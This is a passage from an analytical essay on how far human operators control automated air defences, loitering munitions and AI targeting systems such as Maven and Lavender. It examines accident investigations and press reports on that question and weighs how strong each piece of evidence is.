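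Other upgrades reduced the operator's role. Russian media reported that a control system tested in 2018 for the Pantsir and S-400 air defences would bypass analysis at command posts. Designers of an Indian missile defence system said that a person might be needed only to abort an interception. Bode and Watts see a general trend towards less control in some specific decisions, and for fast missiles that seems right. But the Phalanx upgrade gave operators more to do against slower targets. This is consistent with designers automating because of speed, and is some evidence against a norm of keeping the operator's role small whatever the target.

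### Attention, complexity and speed

Bode describes several ways supervising an air defence system can be harder than operating one, and considers them factors in the mistaken shooting down of airliners and friendly aircraft. One is the loss of situational awareness, the ability to know what is around you, understand it and anticipate what will happen next. Someone who tracks aircraft by hand builds up this awareness by doing the work, whereas a supervisor may have almost nothing to do for hours and then too much to do within seconds.

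Complexity makes it hard for operators to judge whether the system is right. The Patriot runs on more than 3.5 million lines of code, can reportedly track up to 100 targets and can guide up to nine missiles at once. No operator could follow all the calculations behind a symbol on the screen. Operators need a simpler understanding of how the system classifies objects and where it tends to go wrong, which the makers and the military have to give them. Without it, they may misread the system's behaviour or accept its output too readily (automation bias).

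Speed is the easiest difficulty to measure. Watts and Bode report response times of about six seconds for the Crotale and Britain's Rapier, five to six for the Goalkeeper, and four to six for Russia's Pantsir. Bode and Watts ask whether anyone can deliberate and, if necessary, abort an attack in that time.

But these figures measure the machine and do not show how long the operator has. The Rapier has a response time of six seconds, yet in one description that Watts and Bode quote, the operator finds the target through a telescope and keeps the crosshairs on it with a joystick while the missile flies. A British soldier explaining the system said it had a "man in the loop". A system with a short response time can therefore still require a good deal of human work.

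More time would not make a supervisor attentive or teach them how the system works, so even with a full minute they may still be unable to tell whether a classification is wrong. A missile's speed may excuse giving the supervisor little time to veto an attack, but it does not explain poor training or a screen that does not show the reasons for a classification. If a military could have corrected these shortcomings, they are better evidence than response times that it has accepted weak control.

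### A time budget for a missile attack

A simple calculation gives the time a crew has before it must fire:

available time = (detection range − last safe engagement range) ÷ closing speed

The last safe engagement range is the distance by which the ship must open fire to stop the missile far enough away. Closing speed is how quickly the gap between missile and ship shrinks. The figures below are invented but realistic.

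| | Slow missile | Fast missile |
|---|---|---|
| Detection range | 16 km | 16 km |
| Last safe engagement range | 2 km | 2 km |
| Closing speed | 280 metres per second | 700 metres per second |
| Available time | 50 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Time to track and identify | 12 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Time left for a decision | 38 seconds | 8 seconds |

The faster missile travels two and a half times as fast as the slower one but leaves only about a fifth as much time for a decision, because tracking and identification take 12 seconds in both cases. An officer with 38 seconds could probably check a flight plan or ask another ship's crew what they see, but with 8 seconds she could do little more than say yes or no.

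The number of incoming missiles can limit the time for a decision as much as their speed does. If four slow missiles arrive together and the officer has to consider each one separately, she has less than ten seconds for each. The catalogue's second indicator, the number of targets a system can handle at once, therefore helps show how far the machine's workload can exceed what a person could check.

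A faster computer can give the operator more time to decide. If tracking and identification took 6 seconds instead of 12, the decision time for the fast missile would rise from 8 seconds to 14. The operator gets this extra time if the system waits until the last safe moment to fire. A short response time means less human control only if designers have set the system to fire as soon as it is ready, and the response time alone does not show whether they have.

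The time a crew has to decide also depends on where its sensors are. If a helicopter or another ship detected both missiles at 40 km, with all else equal, the officer would have about two minutes for the slow missile and 42 seconds for the fast one. A navy that sends a ship out alone accepts a shorter decision time, though it may have good reasons for doing so.

### Loitering munitions and uncertainty about place and time

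*Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains why older defensive systems are comparatively easy to control. Their users know roughly where the weapon will apply force and are close enough to notice changes and switch it off. The targets are munitions in the sky, which have fairly simple profiles, so users have a good chance of understanding what might trigger an attack. *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2022), by Stop Killer Robots, notes that, with the exception of landmines, designers first automated targeting mainly at sea and in the air, where there is generally less to confuse a sensor.

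A loitering munition can weaken all of these conditions. It flies away from its user, waits, and may search for a vehicle or a person among many similar objects. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the 1980s, has a range of 200 km and can stay in the air for nine hours. It flies to a set area, searches for radar signals on preset frequencies, and can dive into the source without immediate supervision. The target is still fairly simple, because few things other than military radars transmit on those frequencies. But the user may not know which radar the Harpy will hit, or when.

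The farther a munition can fly and the longer it can wait, the harder it is to know where and when it will strike. If a weapon may search its full range, increasing that range from 5 km to 50 km expands the area that someone has to know about from about 79 square kilometres to about 7,850. Endurance adds to the problem because a street that an operator correctly judges to be empty at launch may be full of people an hour later.

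Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, conclude that this uncertainty may make control more nominal than meaningful. They acknowledge that manufacturers advertise most current models as needing a person's approval. The operator watches through a two-way radio link, authorises the strike and can call it off if the situation changes. An operator using the weapon this way does not need to know the target at launch, because the important decision comes later, when a camera is over the scene. A long flight may improve that decision by giving the operator more time to look.

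The uncertainty is therefore most serious when the operator loses the link, stops watching or lets the software choose. How serious it is in other cases depends on what she can see on her screen and how many drones she has to supervise. Watts and Bode record the type of camera, but the type is weak evidence of whether an operator can recognise a civilian in the picture.

On paper, most makers of loitering munitions, which are slower than air defence weapons, give the operator the power to approve and abort attacks. This supports the view that speed, more than a norm, keeps the operator's role small in air defence. The Mini Harpy's design suggests that the type of target also matters. It can reportedly attack a transmitting radar without help, but needs a person to guide it by camera to a target that does not transmit.

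### The ability to attack without approval

Many manufacturers also hint that their weapons could attack without a person's approval. This is technically plausible, because if a munition can already identify, track and select a target, the operator's approval may be only a condition in the software. A military might then remove that condition without any change visible to outsiders.

Watts and Bode call such features "latent" and say they cannot claim to know whether anyone has fielded them. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers it unclear whether any military has used even the Harpy in an autonomous mode. The ability to attack autonomously also does not require advanced AI. Bode and Watts found references to AI for only two of the 24 munitions, Russia's Lancet-3 and Turkey's Kargu-2.

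There is a dispute over whether the Kargu-2, a small multirotor drone made by the Turkish company STM, has ever used its latent ability to attack without human intervention. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya described it as a lethal autonomous weapon system. According to Bode's account of the panel's report, forces affiliated with the Libyan government used the Kargu-2 against militias in March 2020, and it attacked them without human supervision or intervention.

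STM disagreed, saying that the operator fully performs the Kargu's missions, in line with what it called the "Man-in-the-Loop principle". But Bode quotes STM's advertising from before the panel's report, which described the drone as having "both autonomous and manual modes", real-time image processing and deep learning, a form of AI that learns patterns from large amounts of data. An article from April 2020 also mentioned that facial recognition might be added.

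The earlier advertising makes the denial less convincing, but it does not prove the panel right. "Autonomous mode" can mean that a drone flies or follows an object by itself but still waits for permission to strike. Even if the Kargu-2 could attack alone, the forces in Libya may have chosen to operate it manually. But STM's general description of how operators use the drone cannot establish what happened in a particular battle. Records from the drones or testimony from their operators could show whether they attacked without approval. Without such evidence, it is reasonable to treat the Kargu-2 as a weapon that may have been able to attack without approval, and the claim that it did so in Libya as unproven.

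STM's reply is better evidence about norms than about what happened in Libya. STM had used autonomy as a selling point, but it stressed human control after the UN panel called its product a lethal autonomous weapon. It presumably expected customers or governments to object to a weapon that kills without a person's approval. This fits Bode's claim that a human must take part, but it does not support the further claim that a small human role is enough, because STM claimed that the operator does everything.

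### What a catalogue cannot show

Brochures are a poor guide to performance. A company may exaggerate automation to impress a buyer, or play it down when the public is worried, and neither companies nor ministries have much reason to publish failed tests. The word "autonomous" is also ambiguous. For an air defence system, it can mean that a battery works without a connection to the wider network, regardless of how much its crew controls. Watts and Bode acknowledge these problems and call their entries indicative rather than definite.

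A list of modes also does not show which mode crews use. That depends largely on the rules of engagement, the orders that set when and how a unit may use force, which militaries rarely publish. In November 2014 Lord Astor of Hever told the House of Lords that in British operations a person had to authorise weapons release even with the Phalanx. The catalogue records that this gun can fire by itself in automatic mode. Perhaps British ships did not use that mode, or perhaps Astor counted switching it on as authorisation. The catalogue does not show which explanation is right, though the two involve very different amounts of control.

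It is even harder to infer what governments approve of from what they buy. Manufacturers had produced some 850 Phalanx guns by 2017, but a navy that wants the gun's speed must also accept the supervisor's small role. A choice between two equally effective systems, one of which gave the operator more control, would be better evidence, but the catalogues don't record one.

On the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, Bode and Watts (2023) argue that loitering munitions set problematic precedents for human control. But a design becomes a precedent only when somebody relies on it to justify another one. Bode and Watts do quote one explicit judgement of weapons in service, a 2020 statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, that Iron Dome and the Phalanx seemed to stay within the bounds of meaningful human control. This statement is better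 evidence of acceptance than any sales figure. The campaign's reasons were that these systems work within tight limits, aim at munitions rather than people and allow a human override. The first two reasons would not apply to a drone that hunts people in a city.

Bode and Watts's advice on loitering munitions does not fit easily with the claim that a small role for the operator has become the norm. They ask states to retain and strengthen "the current standard of real-time, direct human assessment" of specific targeting decisions. If that is the current standard, a brief or uninformed approval falls short of what states accept, even if that is all many operators can give.

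## What accident investigations show about operators who supervise weapons

Accident investigators try to find out what operators do when a target appears, which brochures don't record. Bode and Watts studied five shoot-downs. Three of these destroyed airliners carrying a total of 764 people: Iran Air 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines MH17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines 752 in 2020. In the other two, American Patriot batteries hit a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. Bode still relied on the same five cases in 2025.

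The accidents may show how little a person who was nominally in charge could do. Only the military's later actions are evidence of a norm, because they may show whether the military thought such limited control was acceptable.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The airliner was 27 minutes late and heading towards the ship. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team used witness accounts and tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system to work out how the cruiser came to shoot it down, and reported its findings in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

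An operator querying the aircraft's transponder received a code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced an F-14. The reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had set the query area over the airport and had to move it by hand to follow the target. Aegis itself received only the airliner's civilian code. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the control room questioned the identification.

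The airliner's crew did not answer repeated radio warnings, though the Navy's standard warnings did not make clear which aircraft a ship was addressing. When the plane was 15 to 12 miles away, a junior operator began to report that it was losing altitude. In fact it was climbing, as his own display would have shown. The air-warfare officer next to the captain passed the report on without checking the readout in front of him. He later said he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. The captain gave the order to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, and two missiles destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

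The crew had seven minutes and five seconds between detecting the aircraft and deciding to fire. The captain knew of a possible threat for about four of those minutes, but he was also directing the gunboat battle. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the captain had less than a minute for the decision itself. Even so, checking the altitude readout would have taken only a second or two. The control room's layout made the mistake easier, because the large screens that the captain and his senior officers watched could not show altitude in real time.

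Iran Air 655 is therefore a poor example of a supervisor who fails to veto a machine's choice. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, its data were accurate, and a person decided to fire. The air-warfare officer trusted his colleagues too much and did not check the machine enough. Bode and Watts give automation a larger role. They report that Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number and that the old number had passed to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Someone who looked up the old number could have got that aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's. Fogarty's team could not explain the altitude mistake, but its medical advisers suggested that the operator, tired, stressed and sure that he was watching an F-14, had perceived what he expected to see.

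Another American ship, the frigate USS Sides, received the same radar data through a data link. According to Bode and Watts, its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a warplane. The Sides had no Aegis system, but it was also about 18 nautical miles away and not in the gunfight, so the comparison cannot show whether automation or the stress of battle made the difference.

The Defense Department was investigating its own forces, which is a reason for caution. But Fogarty's findings contradicted the first public account by Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had said that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor, whereas Fogarty found that it was climbing and inside the corridor. Fogarty's willingness to contradict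 the country's most senior officer makes the factual part of his report more credible.

### The two Patriot shoot-downs

John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) is an insider's account of the Patriot. Hawley, a psychologist, began studying the system for the US Army in the late 1970s and led the Army's efforts to improve operators' vigilance after the 2003 accidents.

A Patriot needs its operator's approval to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the operator can only stop it from firing. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and objects are easier to confuse. When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode.

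In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode because Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for a person to manage each step. Some crews reported near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army came home confident in the system and then reduced crews' training and experience. Hawley unsuccessfully warned against relying on automatic mode and gave his reasons in a 1992 paper. This is probably the clearest example so far of the process Bode describes. The Army's original guidance ruled out automatic mode, an emergency justified using it against one kind of target, and within a decade crews were learning to trust it.

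In March 2003, the Tornado was returning through airspace that a Patriot battery was defending. The Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the Patriot crew believed they were under attack. They queried the aircraft's transponder, got no answer, and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The officer who made the decision was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training, according to an account that Bode and Watts quote.

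The British inquiry reportedly found that the classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, although they could have been limited to those Iraq was known to have. It also listed the crew's training, the condition of the Tornado's transponder and the battery's operating on its own. With better communications, the crew could presumably have asked whether a friendly aircraft was due. The inquiry wrote that the crew had a minute "to decide whether to engage", which sounds more like approval than a missed chance to veto. The lieutenant could say yes or no, but had almost nothing to go on except the system's classification.

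Commanders responded by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which gave people a chance to check the target first. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that the system displayed as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, intending only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were still in automatic mode, which he either did not know or had forgotten, and the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor searched with its own seeker, found the F-18 and destroyed it.

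The director could have asked which mode the batteries were in before he gave the order. After the launch, the only remaining safeguard was to abort the missile in flight. Hawley's main criticism of the design is that automatic mode is nearly all or nothing, and an operator has few points at which to influence an engagement. The standby order was an attempt to add such a point. It shows that commanders in the field wanted more human control after the first accident and had to improvise it with a switch whose meaning their own staff could misunderstand.

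### How far automation explains each case

Automation contributed most to the loss of the F-18, since the system created the target and fired when nobody meant it to. It also explains much of the Tornado case, though the aircraft's transponder and the battery's isolation mattered too. In the Iran Air case, it contributed mainly through a confusing display and perhaps the changed track number.

Automation is harder to blame for the loss of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752. On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had attacked bases in Iraq that housed American troops, an Iranian crew near Tehran fired two missiles from a Tor-M1 air defence system and killed all 176 people on the airliner. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh of the Revolutionary Guards said that the air defence network had warned of incoming cruise missiles and that the operator mistook the airliner for one. By his account, the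 operator had about ten seconds to decide and could not reach his superiors for authorisation.

Bode and Watts point out that the Tor's software would not have classified an airliner as a cruise missile, because the two fly so differently. This suggests that the crew was operating the system manually. If so, a false warning, a failed communication link and a decision to fire without permission explain more of the shootdown than automation does. The account of these events comes from the force that fired the missiles, and Iranian officials had at first denied that any missile hit the aircraft.

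MH17 provides the weakest evidence of the five cases. It is unclear how much of the engagement was automatic. The Dutch Safety Board established that a Buk missile destroyed the aircraft over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing 298 people. Bode and Watts conclude that the launching vehicle was probably working without the separate radar and command vehicles that normally support it. They cite experts who think the crew mistook the airliner for a Ukrainian military transport, when more than ten Ukrainian military aircraft had been shot down over the region in four weeks. If those experts are right, the crew deliberately attacked the wrong target. Better information might have prevented this, but the crew lacked that information because of how the launcher was deployed.

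Bode and Watts object that talk of human error distracts from the way technology limits what operators can see and do. This objection is strong for the Vincennes, whose screens hid the most useful number, but weaker for a crew that probably fired by hand after a false warning. Only two strong cases remain, and both involve the same weapon and army in the same few weeks of one war.

### What the militaries changed afterwards

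A military can respond to an accident by blaming the crew, retraining operators, changing the rules for automatic mode or redesigning the human role. Depending on the details, most of these responses can be evidence for or against the view that the military considers reduced human control appropriate.

| Response | Suggests the small role was accepted | Suggests it was rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | Superiors punish someone for not using a veto and leave the arrangement alone | Superiors blame whoever gave the operator too little time or information |
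| Retraining | Crews practise the same procedure until they are quicker at it | Crews learn to question the machine and get the time to become good at it |
| Rules for automatic mode | Crews go back to automatic fire after a brief pause | The military gives up automatic fire and accepts a weaker defence |
| Redesign | Engineers correct the software fault and nothing else | Engineers give operators more information, time or chances to intervene |

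Crist and Crowe disagreed about blame for the Iran Air disaster. Crist sent the air-warfare officer a letter of censure for failing to make sure that his information was accurate, and thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was, and argued that nobody can double-check every piece of data in battle. He recommended withdrawing the letter, partly because publicity had defeated the purpose of a private letter, and the defence secretary had it withdrawn. But Crowe also wrote that officers should "clearly" confirm important reports, such as a descent, in future.

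After the loss of the F-18, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not ended the engagement once the missile was in the air. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, since the crews in both Patriot accidents had done what the Army had trained them to do. The recommendation is some evidence for Bode's claim, because blaming a person for not using a last-second abort makes sense only if one thinks the abort gave him enough control. Iran's statement that "one of our members" had made the mistake is much weaker evidence, because a government explaining a disaster has an obvious reason to blame an individual.

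Retraining changed what the Army expected of Patriot crews more than it improved their ability to meet those expectations. Before the war, the Army told crews to trust the system without question and judged them largely by their performance in rote drills. Afterwards it accepted that the system could be wrong, and instructors taught trainees to query its classifications. But the Army did not lengthen training much, and it kept moving people to other jobs before they became proficient. Hawley wrote in 2017 that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script.

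The clearest rejection of the supervisor's small role came from the US Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations. After the second shoot-down, it barred them from firing, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved the engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get approval, so the decision effectively took the Patriot out of the war. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. Bode and Watts mention the change only in a footnote, although it is the best evidence in their five cases against the view that the military accepted this role.

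This evidence isn't conclusive. The Air Force may have cared more about protecting aircraft than about the quality of human control, and moving a decision to a higher headquarters does not ensure that the person there understands the radar track any better. The restriction also did little harm, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that the Patriots needed to stop. A military that kept such a rule while missiles were getting through would have shown a much firmer commitment to human control.

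Aegis was redesigned more extensively than the Patriot. Crowe recommended that engineers consider showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and that they find ways to separate crucial information from the rest. Bode and Watts report that a seven-year research project led to changes in the displays. These changes could make the existing human role easier, which suggests that the Navy thought the role was worth keeping and had been badly supported. The Army added oversight to the Patriot's chain of command, but Hawley does not describe any comparable redesign of the system's automatic mode.

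A military may leave a weapon's design unchanged even if it doesn't approve of it. Hawley explains that the Pentagon usually fixes a weapon's requirements at the start and leaves most serious evaluation until development is nearly complete, when there is seldom money or time to go back. Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly argued in April 2026 that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field, so an independent check should come before the contract. If they are right, a military can keep operators in a role it dislikes for decades because changing that role is expensive.

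Bode and Watts infer that states have implicitly accepted the compromised role, since they knew of the problems and kept adding automation. What the militaries did supports a narrower conclusion. The US Army stopped demanding unquestioning trust, and the Air Force stopped letting batteries fire automatically at their own discretion, but both kept the idea of a person supervising a largely automatic weapon. Hawley does not want them to abandon that idea either. He thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, provided that crews are expert and know when to doubt the system.

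Hawley offers one piece of direct testimony about what people in the field consider sufficient. American air and missile defences have to operate under "positive human control", a term nobody has clearly defined. He reports that decision makers, developers and users confidently say they meet this requirement, even when the control amounts to "not much more than having a warm body at the system's control station". This is very close to Bode's norm, under which a person must be present and their presence is enough.

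The observation comes from one man, who has 35 years' experience of the system but names no official who said it. The legal background is also less clear than Bode and Watts suggest. They cite a 1987 law as requiring an affirmative human decision before ballistic missile defences such as the Patriot use lethal force. But the text that Hawley quotes covers strategic defences against missiles in the boost or post-boost phase, soon after launch, and the Patriot intercepts missiles near the end of their flight. Under that wording, there was no such legal duty for officials to weaken in the Patriot's case, though they may well have weakened a military policy.

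### The engagements that nobody investigates

All this evidence comes from failures. Bode and Watts chose these five cases because they were prominent, and inquiries rarely follow an engagement that goes well. A study of accidents would leave out the 2024 engagement in which a Phalanx gun saved USS Gravely, and any time an operator correctly stopped an automatic system from firing. The cases can therefore show how supervision fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

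The Patriot is the only one of the five with even a rough friendly-fire rate. Hawley counts 11 engagements during the invasion of Iraq, two of which hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 per cent that the Army called unacceptable. But the sample is tiny and excludes the tracks on which crews held fire. It also excludes an incident in which a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot attacked the battery before it could shoot.

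The Vincennes investigators did record some ordinary encounters. In the month before the disaster, US ships in the region challenged aircraft by radio 150 times, including 125 challenges to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial flights. A crew with that experience had some reason to expect an unidentified aircraft to be military. The Navy also seems to have usually managed such encounters without destroying anything, though the figures do not measure how much Aegis or its operators contributed.

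Tests and exercises are a partial remedy, because militaries hold them whether or not anything has gone wrong. A Pentagon advisory board that reviewed the Patriot after 2003 noted that the Patriot's system for telling friend from foe had already performed poorly in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had made a robust fix. This finding and Hawley's reports of repeated mistakes in later tests make it unlikely that the two shoot-downs were simply bad luck.

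Operators can also fail by holding fire. In May 1987 the captain of the frigate USS Stark decided not to engage an Iraqi jet that his crew had been watching, and the jet hit the ship with two missiles, killing 37 American sailors. The Navy then revised its rules to stress that captains did not have to wait for an attack before defending their ships. The Vincennes was operating under the revised rules when it fired on Iran Air 655 in July 1988.

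## What is reported about AI in targeting in current wars

An air defence crew has the least control in the seconds before its weapon fires. With a decision support system, people can lose control much earlier, perhaps days before an attack. An officer still approves each target and may examine it carefully, but software has already influenced which targets she sees and in what order.

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by the monitoring group Airwars and the AI Now Institute, illustrates AI targeting with a fictional attack on a town. Algorithms scan satellite images and flag twelve sites of unusual activity as potential targets. One is a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. Nobody has decided anything about the building yet, but analysts will now look at it as a suspected military site.

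The officer's review can correct some mistakes. If the software flags a clinic and her screen shows an ambulance outside, she can reject the target. But she can't review a site the software never flagged, and if she has time for only five of the twelve, the ranking determines which five she examines.

Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, divide decision support software into three types: systems that collect and display data, systems that predict (for example, whether a person belongs to an armed group), and systems that recommend an action. They warn that the word "support" implies that the software helps, when it may also weaken the human role.

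*Stop Saying “AI”* (2026), an article on military systems, argues that criticisms of one type of system do not always apply to another. For example, a good reviewer can prevent an attack when software proposes a bad target, but there is no reviewer when a drone selects its own target.

### Speed, volume and the division of labour

In her 2025 work on decision support, Bode defines human agency as the capacity to understand the context, make deliberative decisions and act on them in a way that ensures responsibility. An officer who may reject any target has formal control, but she has little agency if she can't tell which ones to reject.

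Speed leaves less time to deliberate, and so does volume, because reviewers have a limited number of working hours:

time per target = (reviewers × hours worked) ÷ number of targets

If twenty officers each work ten hours, they can spend an hour on each of 200 targets. If software raises the number of targets to 2,000, they have six minutes for each. The army could restore the hour by adding 180 officers or by considering fewer targets. It can control its pace much more than a ship's crew under missile attack can, so a very short time for reviewing a target is better evidence of what a military accepts than a very short time for a veto.

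Division of labour makes it harder to understand the target. One person labels the training images, another sets the score above which the software flags something, an analyst writes up the target and a commander approves it. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 per cent of the work of targeting. They add that militaries may link several systems, so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. Each person can reasonably assume that somebody else has checked the earlier steps. Bode fears that people become cogs in such an arrangement, and that automation bias and a general preference for action over inaction will push them to approve targets.

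Commanders relied on other people's work long before AI, but they could ask a colleague to explain an assessment they doubted. An AI model may give a score without reasons. Bode bases this part of her argument largely on press reports about the American, Israeli and Ukrainian systems, so its strength depends on how accurate those reports are.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to help analysts who had been going through drone video by hand. By the end of that year it was supporting operations against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. It has since grown into the Maven Smart System, a display built by the American company Palantir that combines satellite images, drone video and other data. In the version that Nadibaidze and colleagues describe, yellow boxes mark potential targets and blue boxes mark places the military must not strike.

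Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that Maven had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. She stressed that the software did not decide to strike and that people double-checked its recommendations. Her statement does not include how long the checks took or how often anyone rejected a recommendation.

One earlier attack illustrates how a detection can lead to a death even when a person decides whether to attack. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State's leader near Barisha, in Syria. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), reports that Maven detected a vehicle the American personnel had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers driving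 home from work. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

The software apparently detected a real vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, a person then wrongly judged it to be hostile. But without the detection, the commander would probably have had no decision to make about the vehicle. Better detection gives people more opportunities to attack, so it can increase civilian harm even when every detection is correct.

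Shabibi also examined Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures from the version of his investigation published in The Intercept. Airwars documented 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived, and 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths in the two years after. The minimum number of deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52.

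Shortly before Maven arrived, however, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the rules for strikes. The Intercept acknowledged this and said AI's role was nearly impossible to establish because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Shabibi is right that the figures give no evidence that Maven reduced harm, but they can't show that it increased harm either.

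The US military used Maven far more widely in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. tportal's *Pentagon prelomio*, a Croatian report based on Reuters, says the military used it in thousands of strikes in three weeks. On 9 March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven an official programme with stable funding. CNA's *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’* quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, by then head of Central Command, confirming that his forces used AI tools and saying that they could cut work from hours or days to seconds.

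The published numbers measure different things. CSIS estimated that the American campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). An article reposted by SoylentNews attributes a figure of 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour to Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, the head of the agency that ran Maven. His figure describes what the software can produce, and an army need not act on every recommendation. Twenty reviewers, for example, would have 72 seconds per recommendation if they had to check all 1,000, but almost half an hour per target if they shared 500 over a twelve-hour day. Nobody has published the real number of reviewers, so the pace of the campaign does not show how carefully they worked.

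Georgetown University researchers found in 2024 that an American army corps had used AI to reduce an intelligence-processing team from 2,000 people to about 20. This is strong evidence that software took over a great deal of human work, but the commentary that reports the finding does not specify whether that work was only tasks such as collating files and drawing maps, or also included checking whether a building is a school.

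According to the same reposted article, Whitworth also said that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, with "no human hands" involved in producing or distributing that particular product. He was talking about intelligence rather than permission to strike, but an official was still presenting the absence of people from an earlier step as progress. That is closer to the kind of justification Bode's theory requires than anything in the weapons catalogues.

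Officials and companies say that people still make the decision to strike. Palantir, for example, says that its software makes no decisions about lethal force and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. But witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

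The deadliest known mistake of the war, the bombing of a school in Minab that killed nearly 200 children and teachers, does not settle this disagreement. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, cites it as a warning about acting quickly on faulty intelligence, but notes that the blame has fallen mainly on human error. That explanation leaves open whether software had flagged the site to the people who made the error.

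### Lavender and the Gospel

The Israeli military called its May 2021 campaign in Gaza "the first AI war", referring to decision support. Two of its systems, the Gospel and Lavender, became well known after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023. According to Dawn's *AI on the battlefield*, the Gospel suggests targets to strike, while Lavender produces a list of people, with scores from 0 to 100 based on data such as family ties and intercepted calls. The Gospel's targets are mainly buildings and other structures.

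Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, told the news site Ynet that the military had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said that with the machine it activated in 2021, it produced 100 a day and attacked half of them. His remark is useful because it comes from a named senior officer who was proud of the system. It also suggests that commanders did not attack every target, though they may have lacked aircraft or time rather than doubted the other half.

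The evidence about Lavender comes mainly from an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, which +972 Magazine published in April 2024. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. According to them, the army approved wide use of the list after checking a sample of several hundred names by hand and finding about 90 per cent of them correct. They said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was male, and one said that he added nothing as a human being except a stamp of approval.

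The army rejected this account in a statement that The Guardian published the same month. It denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each proposed target independently and verify that it met the requirements of international law and the army's own rules.

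Both accounts could be partly true, since officers can neglect a check that the rules require. The army's statement did not answer the figure of 20 seconds directly by giving a typical review time, but it did not defend 20 seconds as sufficient either. It claimed that analysts did much more, as the maker of the Kargu-2 drone had claimed about its operators. The army therefore denied in public that its human check was a token one, which is evidence against the view that states openly regard token checks as appropriate.

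The officers' account, if accurate, is still the strongest evidence from any current war for the norm that Bode describes. Reviewing 37,000 people for twenty seconds each would take about 206 hours. A hundred reviewers working 62 hours each could have given each person ten minutes. More time would not have helped without better information, and some targets may have moved before a longer review was finished. But a large army could have spent longer on most names, so the need for speed alone does not explain such short reviews.

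The reported test matters even more than the review time. If the sample represented the whole list, a 10 per cent error rate means that about 3,700 of the people on it were not militants. A commander who approved the list after such a result would have decided that this many errors were tolerable and that later officers did not need to find them. A written order to that effect would be very strong evidence, but so far the public has only the officers' accounts.

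### Ukraine and Russia

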